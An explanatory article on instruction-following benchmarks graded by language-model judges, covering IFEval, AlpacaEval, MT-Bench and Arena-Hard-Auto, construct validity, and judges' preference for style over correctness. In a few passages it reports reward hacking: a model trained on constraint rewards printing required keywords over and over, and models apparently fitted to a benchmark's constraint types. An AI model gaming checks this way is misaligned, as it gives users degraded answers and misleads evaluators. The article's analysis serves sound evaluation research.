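# Instruction-following benchmarks scored by language-model judges: what they measure and how they relate to general capability

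## Instruction-following benchmarks and what it means for one to be valid

An instruction-following benchmark is a set of written requests and a scoring method that researchers use to compare how well large language models do what users ask. Some requests have one right answer, but most requests people type into an assistant, such as for a business plan, a poem or advice, do not. To score these, many benchmarks use a second language model, called the judge, which grades each answer or picks the better of two. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto all work this way.

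Developers publish the scores, and readers often take a high one as a sign that the model is generally capable. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that researchers report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. Whether this is defensible for scores given by language-model judges depends on evidence, mostly from correlations and training experiments. Understanding that evidence requires some terms from machine learning and psychology, where people have argued over what a test score means since at least the 1920s.

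### One answer, three scores

An older way to score free text automatically is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example where this fails. Someone asks for a weekend activity, and the reference answer recommends sports. A reply that recommends dinner with friends may be just as good, but it scores close to zero because it shares almost no words with the reference. Adding a few more references hardly helps, because open-ended requests have too many acceptable replies for any short list to serve as an answer key.

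*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark. One of its prompts suits all three of the scoring methods now in use. In it, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the name, location and year under numbered keys, in fewer than 487 words. The sample reply gives only John Gamgee, London and 1876.

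Rule-checked benchmarks such as IFEval run a short program on the reply. If the prompt asks for fewer than 487 words, the program counts the words and passes any reply under that limit, even if the reply gets the person and the century wrong.

A ground-truth benchmark compares the reply with a stored correct answer or, if the reply is code, runs tests on it. If the stored answer is "John Gamgee", this reply is correct, and a 600-word reply that gave the same answer would be too. MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), GPQA (hard science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) are ground-truth benchmarks.

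A judged benchmark sends the prompt and the reply to a judge, often with a baseline answer, which is a fixed model's reply to the same prompt. If the baseline answer takes three paragraphs to explain how Gamgee kept the ice frozen, the judge may prefer it for its detail, or prefer the short reply for its directness. No stored answer shows which preference is right, and the judge may also miss a wrong date. The tested model's win rate is the probability that the judge prefers its reply, averaged over all the prompts.

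### Compliance and quality

"Instruction following" can mean compliance, which is whether the answer meets the constraints the user stated, or quality, which is how good the answer is overall for the person who asked.

Compliance is the easier of the two to define, though only for some constraints. Zhou and colleagues left instructions such as "write with a funny tone" out of IFEval because nobody has a clear standard for when a reply has met them. They kept 25 types of instruction that a program can verify (word counts, required keywords, no commas, output in a given data format) and wrote 541 prompts around them. Even then, a plain text match fails if the user wants an email to end with a certain postscript and the model puts it in bold, so IFEval has both a strict score and a loose one. The loose score checks eight versions of each reply, made by removing different combinations of formatting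 marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the reply if any version passes. This accepts the bold postscript, but it also sometimes passes a reply that broke its word limit.

In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts on the strict score. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that by mid-2025 some models a tiny fraction of the size of the leading ones scored above 80%. They suspected that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they built IFBench, with 58 new types, to find out. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong on IFEval, scored below 50% on IFBench. Scores on IFBench have since risen unevenly, according to Ai2, the institute that developed it. The newest benchmark in this family, *ComplexIF* (2026), combines many constraints across long conversations. As of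 November 2026, the 14 models tested on it were far from solving it.

A rule check is also limited to what appears in the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. A model that skimmed all the files at once could produce the same report as one that followed the instruction.

Quality is harder to define because it has several parts that can conflict. Zhang and colleagues compare two replies about getting the smell out of gym shoes. One is two sentences long, and the other is a seven-item list covering baking soda, the freezer and foot powder. Which is better depends on whether the reader wants a complete answer or a quick one. For their own benchmark, they therefore collected separate ratings for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. When a benchmark collects only one overall verdict, the judge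 decides how to weight these qualities.

Judges can grade compliance, as rule checks do, as well as quality. *ComplexIF* uses a program to check format constraints and a judge to check instructions about meaning. When a judge picks the better of two answers overall, compliance presumably affects the verdict too, but nobody has set how much it counts.

### How developers train a model to follow instructions

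Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers, written by people or by other models, and adjust the model until it tends to reproduce those answers. The examples therefore set the style of its replies as well as their content.

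Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method, and SimPO is a later variant. A person, a language-model judge or a program can choose between the answers. Pyatkin and colleagues, for instance, built pairs in which the chosen answer met every constraint and the rejected answer broke at least one.

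In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, and each answer receives a numerical reward. Training makes answers like those with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from matching a known correct answer, from a rule check, from a judge, or from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. In their main experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each prompt and used a rule check as the reward.

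That experiment also shows that a model can get much better at following constraints while the quality of its answers falls. It started with Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters that had already gone through fine-tuning and DPO. Reinforcement learning on constraints raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a judged benchmark, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also rated how well the replies answered each prompt with the constraint deleted, and it rated the retrained model lower than the original. In an extreme case, the model was given a mathematics problem about a flower shop with a list of required keywords, and it printed the keywords over and over.

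This result was arguably to be expected, since the reward counted only constraints, but a milder intervention had a similar effect. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of selecting a smaller, better set of examples for fine-tuning. Selection improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where training on all the data worked best.

### Construct validity

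Psychologists use the term construct validity when they ask whether an interpretation of a test score is justified, and the same question applies to judged scores. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called a trait that no one can observe directly, such as anxiety, a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its users say it measures.

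Their worked example starts with a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, as expected if it measures anxiety. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for the anxiety interpretation rests on all these results together.

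Three kinds of evidence matter most for a benchmark's validity. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement with measures of different things. Predictive evidence is success in forecasting some outside result. Cronbach and Meehl listed predictive validity separately from construct validity, but reviewers of AI benchmarks now usually treat it as part of the evidence for construct validity.

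The first two come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They pointed out that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests meant to measure something else. Their classic example was a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its sense-of-humour section correlated 0.48 with the comprehension section of an ordinary mental alertness test, but only about 0.3 with two other sections of the social intelligence test. There was little sign that the test measured a separate social intelligence.

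They also argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The raters' general impression of each child had outweighed the specific traits, which is known as the halo effect. An AI judge is also a rater, so the same concern applies to its scores.

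Some recent evidence suggests that benchmarks can agree because they share a scoring method rather than a concept. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. They then tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring method explained the agreement within a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. When they divided the benchmarks into judge-scored and all others, sharing a method strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.53) and sharing a concept did not (−0.06). When they divided scoring methods more finely, sharing a concept had some influence, though less than sharing a method (0.14 against 0.28). The subset contained no general chat benchmarks like AlpacaEval, so the result is only a warning about them.

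Whether a correlation supports a benchmark's validity depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. A high correlation with MMLU is convergent evidence if judged scores are meant to measure general capability, but it is a failure of discriminant validity if they are meant to measure instruction following as a separate skill. People make both claims about the same leaderboards.

There is also no perfect standard to check a benchmark against. Even human votes, the obvious candidate for judged benchmarks, are imperfect because voters can be swayed or mistaken too. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar problem with Binet's intelligence scale, which first won acceptance because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. Psychologists later came to trust the scale over the teachers.

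For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others of its kind, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Language-model judges did at least part of the scoring in 17.1%. These percentages are approximate, since second reviewers agreed only moderately with the first on a sample of the papers. The review also didn't cover benchmarks that companies released outside conferences.

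Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K these are multi-step mathematical reasoning, school word problems and an exact match with the right number. In a judged benchmark the phenomenon is something like helpfulness, the task is a few hundred prompts and the metric is another model's preference, which needs much more evidence to justify it than an exact match does.

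### Correlation and range restriction

Most of the evidence on judged benchmarks comes as correlations, in one of two forms. Pearson's correlation shows how close the points come to a straight line when each model is a point with one benchmark's score on each axis:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are model $i$'s two scores, and the barred letters are the averages. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so it depends only on how the two benchmarks order the models. Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 on one benchmark and 50, 60, 65, 70 and 72 on another. The order is identical, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is about 0.80, because the last model beats the fourth by 50 points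 on the first benchmark but by only 2 on the second.

The correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings depends on whether each data point is a single answer or an average over many. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of two groups of human raters. Across single answers, the Pearson correlations were 0.66 and 0.56. When the ratings were averaged over each set of prompts, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90, because the quirks of individual ratings cancel out. GPT-4 is long out of date, but averaging has the same effect on newer judges' ratings, so a judge can rank models well even if its rating of any single answer is unreliable.

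It matters just as much which models are in the sample. Range restriction is the drop in a correlation that occurs when the sample covers only a narrow band of scores. Height predicts success at basketball quite well in the general population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If the correlation is $r$ in the full group, and a selected group has only a fraction $u$ of the original spread on one measure, the new correlation is

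$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

provided the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it. A correlation of 0.9 across models of every size falls to about 0.53 among a group with three-tenths of the spread. Nothing about the benchmarks has changed.

Saturation causes a similar problem, since a benchmark on which every model scores around 95% has almost no spread. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks for this reason. A very wide range of models causes the opposite error, which is easier to overlook. The open models in their study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Across that range, large models beat small ones at nearly everything, so almost any two capability tests will correlate. A high correlation in such a sample is weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same specific skill.

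### What "general capability" means in practice

In practice, general capability means performance across a broad set of ground-truth and agentic benchmarks, since nobody measures it directly. An agentic benchmark requires the model to carry out a task in several steps with tools. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* shows the range of benchmarks, from questions about images from 30 academic disciplines to a test in which an agent traces the cause of a computer system failure from its alerts and logs. Whether performance on all these benchmarks reflects one underlying dimension, a general factor, is a separate question.

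Some of these collections already include the kinds of scores they are being compared with. Artificial Analysis combines results into an Intelligence Index that has included IFBench, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the vote-based Arena leaderboard along with MMLU. A correlation between IFBench and an index that includes it is partly a correlation of IFBench with itself, so a fair comparison has to remove IFBench from the index first. Removing the overlap completely may be impossible, because scores based on ground-truth answers also depend a little on following instructions. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a specific format, and a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong can lose the mark.

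## How a judged benchmark turns answers into a score

A judged benchmark needs prompts, a judge, instructions that set the form of the judge's verdict, and a rule for combining the verdicts into one number. The three best-known designs date from 2023 and 2024 and differ at almost every step.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 80, with two turns each | 500 |
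| Baseline answers | GPT-4 Turbo | none | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | probability of preferring the tested model's answer | grade out of 10 | one of five labels |
| Order of the two answers | random | only one answer | both orders |
| Score | average probability | average grade | win rate from a Bradley–Terry model |

### From a prompt to a verdict

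AlpacaEval has the simplest procedure. A developer runs the model on 805 fixed instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chat model. For each instruction, the software puts the model's answer and the baseline answer in random order and asks the judge which is better. The first version recorded only the winner. Version 2 reads the probability that the judge assigns to each choice, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. If the judge prefers the tested model's answers to three prompts with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the win rate is their average, 56.7%. Counting winners would give two out of three. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write this as

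$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

where $x$ is an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline model $b$, $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all instructions. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

A win rate means little unless the reader knows the baseline. Version 1 of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as its baseline, and GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, according to the benchmark's documentation. On the version 2 leaderboard, where GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers, GPT-4's win rate is 23.6%.

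MT-Bench grades a model's answers without comparing them to a baseline. The benchmark, described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, role-play, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge grades the reply to each turn out of 10, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades.

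Grading takes relatively few judgments, because adding a model means judging only that model's answers. Comparing every pair among 20 models would take 190 comparisons per prompt. But Zheng and colleagues warned that grades can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons if the judge changes. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline is a compromise that requires only one comparison per model for each prompt.

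Arena-Hard-Auto also compares each answer with a baseline, but its judge follows more steps. Under the instructions published in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the judge must first write its own answer to the prompt, then compare both models' answers with it and correct any mistakes. Next, it considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative, and what important information is missing. Finally, it picks one of five labels, from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other.

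Any benchmark that shows the judge two answers has to account for their order, which can affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and in 30% it favoured whichever answer came first. AlpacaEval randomises the order, which cancels this bias on average. Arena-Hard-Auto judges each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of verdicts to 1,000 for its 500 prompts.

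### From verdicts to a win rate

Arena-Hard-Auto combines its verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their contests. It gives each model a strength, $\beta$, and sets the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A logistic regression then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

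For example, a model judged on five prompts in both orders gets ten verdicts. The judge rates its answer significantly better than the baseline's once, slightly better four times, tied twice, slightly worse twice and significantly worse once. If a "significantly" verdict counts as three ordinary results and a tie as half a win for each side, the model has 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 wins and the baseline has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The best-fitting difference in strength is ln(8/6), about 0.29, which the formula converts to a win rate of 8/14, or 57.1%. Counting every verdict equally would give 60%.

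If one of the slight losses had been heavy, the weighted win rate would drop to 50%, while the unweighted rate would stay at 60%. The benchmark has five labels to capture this difference. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), by the benchmark's developers at LMSYS, explains that penalising heavy losses more than slight ones helped to separate the models.

The regression adds nothing in this example because every model faces only the baseline, so the fitted win rate is just the model's share of the wins. The formula is more useful when models face different opponents, as in Chatbot Arena. If model A beats the baseline 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and model B beats it 60% of the time (1.5 to 1), the formula predicts that A will beat B 67% of the time (2 to 1).

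That prediction assumes that preferences are consistent from one opponent to the next. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Style Outweighs Substance* that preferences between texts don't have to be consistent. A judge can prefer A to the baseline and the baseline to B, and still prefer B to A. Rankings against different baselines may therefore differ.

### Sampling error

The prompts are a small sample of what people might ask, and a different sample would have given a different score. If each prompt produces a win or a loss and the true win rate is $p$, the standard error over $n$ prompts is

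$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For scores near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points on Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 prompts and 1.8 points on AlpacaEval's 805. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far on each side, so an Arena-Hard-Auto score of 50% means roughly 46% to 54%. If two models' errors were independent, their Arena-Hard-Auto scores would have to differ by about six points before the gap was clearly more than chance. But both models answer the same prompts, so they share some of the error, and comparing them prompt by prompt can detect smaller gaps.

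The published intervals for Arena-Hard-Auto are narrower than this. On LMSYS's leaderboard, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8%, with an interval of about two points either way. The developers calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means they redrew the results at random with replacement 100 times and measured how much the recomputed score varied. Ties narrow the interval a little, because a tie lies between a win and a loss. Some of the remaining gap may come from counting verdicts from the two answer orders as separate results. A thousand independent verdicts would give an interval of about three points either way, but a second verdict on the same two answers adds little information about how the model would do on other prompts.

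The judge's inconsistency adds much less error. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same model three times, and the model's score stayed between 22.75% and 23.05%.

### Choosing prompts that separate models

A benchmark with only a few hundred prompts needs prompts that bring out differences between models. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 queries from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. Software then grouped the rest by meaning into about 4,000 topics.

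Next, GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. For example, a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video has all seven, while "Yo, what up my brother" has none. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

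This leaves mostly well-defined technical problems. When GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 75,000 Arena queries in the same way, only 17.9% had six or more of the qualities. A high score on Arena-Hard-Auto is therefore evidence that a model handles hard, often technical requests well, and these are a minority of what Arena's users ask.

Li and colleagues tested the result with new measures of benchmark quality. One is separability, the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the 190 pairs among 20 models (about 166), the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval separated 83.2%, and MT-Bench separated 22.6% (about 43).

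The second measure, agreement with confidence, covers the pairs of models that Chatbot Arena's human votes can separate. A benchmark gets 1 for each pair it confidently ranks the same way as the votes, −1 for each it confidently ranks the other way, and 0 for each it cannot separate. The average is its agreement score. A rank correlation ignores how confident each ranking is, so MT-Bench could have a correlation of 0.90 with the Arena and an agreement score of only 26.6%.

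Li and colleagues also measured how well each benchmark predicts human votes. A benchmark's scores and their uncertainty imply a probability that one model is better than another. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome in the human votes (1 or 0), so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a more cautious prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 or 0.36. Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.069, compared with 0.09 for MT-Bench and 0.11 for AlpacaEval.

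Separability alone is not evidence of validity. A rule that always chose the longer answer would reliably separate wordy models from terse ones. Using GPT-4 Turbo both to select the prompts and to judge the answers is also somewhat circular. To check its role in selection, Li and colleagues repeated that step with Llama 3 70B, and the resulting prompts worked about as well.

### Checklists, rubrics and human-written answers

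In all three designs, the judge largely decides what makes an answer good, but some later designs leave it less freedom. In a checklist benchmark, a person or a model first breaks each request into separate requirements, and the judge answers a yes-or-no question about each. For IFEval's ice-rink prompt, the questions could be whether the reply names the builder, the location and the year. The score is the percentage of requirements met. A rubric is similar, but it can give some requirements more weight or describe several levels of quality. *FairJudge* (2026) lists Prometheus and Auto-J among the models built to judge with explicit rubrics.

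A checklist makes a verdict easier to audit, because anyone can see which requirement the answer failed. But the verdict doesn't cover anything the checklist leaves out. A reply could pass all three ice-rink questions and still be rambling or confusing, so a checklist score usually reflects compliance more than overall quality.

It is less clear whether such methods make judges more accurate. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested two related methods in *REIFE*, using 25 open models as judges. The judges agreed with human choices 66.2% of the time when simply asked to choose the better answer, and 67.1% when they first wrote their own criteria and then applied them. Agreement fell to 60.8% when they compared the answers on several aspects in a single pass. Neither method used a fixed list of yes-or-no requirements, so a real checklist could do better or worse.

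Another way to constrain a judge is to show it a good answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers judged in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it was also given a reference solution.

*Human Response-Guided Evaluation of Instruction Following in Language Models* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to open-ended requests. Its benchmark, HREF, has 4,258 prompts, each with a human-written answer, in 11 categories such as brainstorming, summarisation and fact-checking. With this many prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of only about 0.8 points. The baseline model is the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the judge is the 70-billion-parameter version. Both are open models that Lyu and colleagues can run themselves, so no outside company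 sees the test prompts or can withdraw the judge.

The judge uses the human answer as a guide but not as the baseline. When Lyu and colleagues asked judges to compare models' answers directly with human ones, the judges strongly preferred the models', probably because of style.

The benchmark scores each category with the method that agreed best with human verdicts on 1,752 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. The judge is given the human answer in seven categories and works without it in brainstorming and summarisation. For open questions and fact-checking, software replaces the judge and measures how similar each answer is to the human one. This mixture agreed with the human verdicts 69.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the judge alone and 67.0% for one person against the others. The 69.4% is probably a little too high, because the methods were chosen using the same data.

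A category's scores can depend heavily on whether they come from a judge or from a measure of similarity to human answers. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 had a win rate of 2.8% in brainstorming and 95.1% on open questions. After preference optimisation as well, it had 51.3% and 56.9%. The model's ability at each task probably changed much less than these scores did. Fine-tuning had likely left it with answers that resembled the human ones in length and wording, which raises scores under the similarity measure but not under the judge. HREF's overall score combines the two kinds of measurement.

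### Which design choices change the ranking

The older designs are still in use. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, offers AlpacaEval with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge and reports the win rate without correcting for answer length.

Replacing a judge with a newer one makes scores hard to compare with earlier results. When LMSYS used Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 Turbo to judge Arena-Hard-Auto, the open model Yi-34B rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 37.9% to 30.6%, which put Yi-34B ahead. Claude rated answers as significantly better less often, and it penalized small errors in code and mathematics less heavily.

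Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the components more systematically in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They ranked 18 models using different combinations of prompts, judge, type of verdict and aggregation, and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The judge made the biggest difference. With AlpacaEval's prompts and judges simply picking the winner, the Spearman correlation ranged from −0.13 with Llama 2 7B as judge to 0.91 with GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard's prompts raised the correlation for all 12 judges, though only slightly for the best ones.

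Asking the judge to choose among five labels usually worked worse than asking it to pick a winner. When Llama 3.1 70B judged AlpacaEval's prompts, using five labels cut the correlation from 0.90 to 0.50. The correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 in a set-up like Arena-Hard-Auto's own, where GPT-4 Turbo compared each model with a GPT-4 baseline. Weaker judges may have more trouble following the longer instructions that five labels require.

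The aggregation method hardly mattered for simple comparisons, where Bradley–Terry and the plain share of wins gave almost identical rankings, but it mattered a great deal for grades. When Llama 3.1 70B graded answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, ranking the models by average grade gave a correlation of 0.56, while treating the higher grade on each prompt as a win gave 0.88. The judge had given most answers nearly the same grade, so the averages were almost equal, but the small differences on each prompt were still informative. All these results cover the full 18 models, and agreement fell sharply for pairs close in ability.

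Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of judge matters more than the instructions given to it. They combined their 25 judges with 15 prompting methods and checked individual verdicts against human choices. Averaged over all the methods, the judges' accuracy ranged from 50%, no better than chance, to 84%. Averaged over all the judges, the methods' accuracy ranged only from 61% to 68%.

More elaborate instructions often made judges less accurate. Across the same judges, accuracy was 64.8% with Arena-Hard's instructions and 59.4% with AlpacaEval's, both lower than with the plain request. With GPT-4o as the judge, however, both sets of instructions beat the plain request by three to four points on MT-Bench answers, but did much worse on pairs designed to mislead a judge. The benchmarks' instructions may therefore suit the ordinary answers they were written for. Gao and colleagues found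 that the judges most accurate on single pairs did not always rank models best.

Feuer and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge and changed the other parts of Arena-Hard-Auto. Changing the baseline model affected the results most, and changing the judge's instructions also had a large effect. Having the judge write its own answer first or see each pair in both orders made little difference, although these steps account for much of the cost.

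Lyu and colleagues found less sensitivity to the judge's instructions. They scored 33 models with four versions of the judge prompt, and the results correlated at 0.95 or higher. But their models ranged from weak early chatbots to some of the best open models of 2024, and such a wide range raises correlations. Feuer and colleagues worked mainly with variants of one eight-billion-parameter model.

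In their most surprising result, Feuer and colleagues found that the ranking of models hardly changed when they replaced Arena-Hard's carefully filtered questions with ones from popular non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians. This seems to conflict with a test by Li and colleagues, in which rankings based on 500 randomly chosen Arena queries matched human voters' rankings much less closely than those based on the filtered prompts. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.73 for two random sets, against 0.95 for the filtered set.

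Both results could be right if difficulty matters more than subject. Random Arena queries include greetings and simple factual questions, which most models handle equally well, while answers to a history question that someone chose to post on Reddit probably vary more in quality. More worryingly, Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges' scores are largely independent of the questions' subject. If that holds for stronger judges than GPT-4o-mini, a high win rate on programming prompts is weak evidence of skill at programming in particular.

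## How judges weigh style, correctness and compliance

The subject of the questions makes little difference to judges' scores, but the style of the answers matters a great deal. In the same 2024 study, Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges reward style over correctness, which was the first clear statement of the problem. Newer tests confirm parts of this conclusion, although the best judges of 2026 recognise correct answers far more reliably than the judges of 2024 did.

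### Style and factual errors in the 2024 experiments

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions so that the judge compared each pair of answers on five criteria as well as overall. The instructions left the judge to decide how much each criterion counted. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

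| Criterion | Pearson correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The style score correlated almost perfectly with the overall score. That doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that formed a general impression first and then graded style to match (the halo effect) would produce the same figure. Correctness also had a high correlation. The correlation for safety is hard to interpret because most models had nearly identical safety scores. The clearest result is that conciseness had almost no relation to the verdict, even though the instructions listed it as a criterion.

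A second experiment tested more directly what causes scores to change. Feuer and colleagues took the top-scoring model's answers, altered all of them in the same way and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 8% when the wording was bland and repetitive, by 13% when each answer contained one factual error, by 63% when the answers were compressed, and by 96% when the tone was sarcastic. These drops are relative, so a score of 40% would fall to about 35% with the errors and below 2% with the sarcasm.

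The researchers inserted the errors by hand and chose important facts. For example, they changed a statement that a condition always held to say that it never held. The comparison is less damning than it looks, because sarcasm runs through a whole answer while the error is in one place, and most users would also dislike an obnoxious assistant. But an answer that says "never" where the truth is "always" can be useless or dangerous, and 13% is a small penalty for that.

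Feuer and colleagues tested only one benchmark, so they warned against assuming that all judged benchmarks behave this way. They also tried only a few of the many possible violations, and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the edits except the factual errors.

The penalty may be small either because GPT-4o-mini missed the errors or because it detected them and gave them little weight. The difference matters for judges today, because a more knowledgeable judge would catch more errors but would not necessarily give them more weight.

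### Criteria that move together

Separate criteria are useful only if the judge's scores distinguish between them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto with the same five criteria and four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Some correlation is natural, since better models tend to be both more correct and more complete. But with correlations this high, a grade for correctness adds very little to a grade for style, and the test lacks discriminant validity.

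The 2025 audit also checked whether the judges followed their own grades. For each comparison $i$, it modelled the overall verdict $o_i$ as a weighted sum of the grades $f_{ij}$ on the five criteria:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

The weights $\beta_j$ are those that best fit the judge's verdicts, so style could count ten times as much as safety. The remainder, $\epsilon_i$, is the part of the verdict that the grades don't explain. It accounted for 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 45% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 52% in QwQ-32B's and 71% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. With reasoning switched off, the share rose to about 60% for QwQ-32B and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. More complicated formulas that let criteria interact explained only a few percentage points more.

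When the criteria don't explain a verdict, the judge may have an unstated preference, but it may also be inconsistent, or its output may be unreadable, in which case the software records no preference. After Arena-Hard-Auto's usual Bradley–Terry step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in scores. Feuer and colleagues argue that this step hides real uncertainty. But some of the increase in explained variation comes from averaging, which removes random differences but not a consistent hidden preference.

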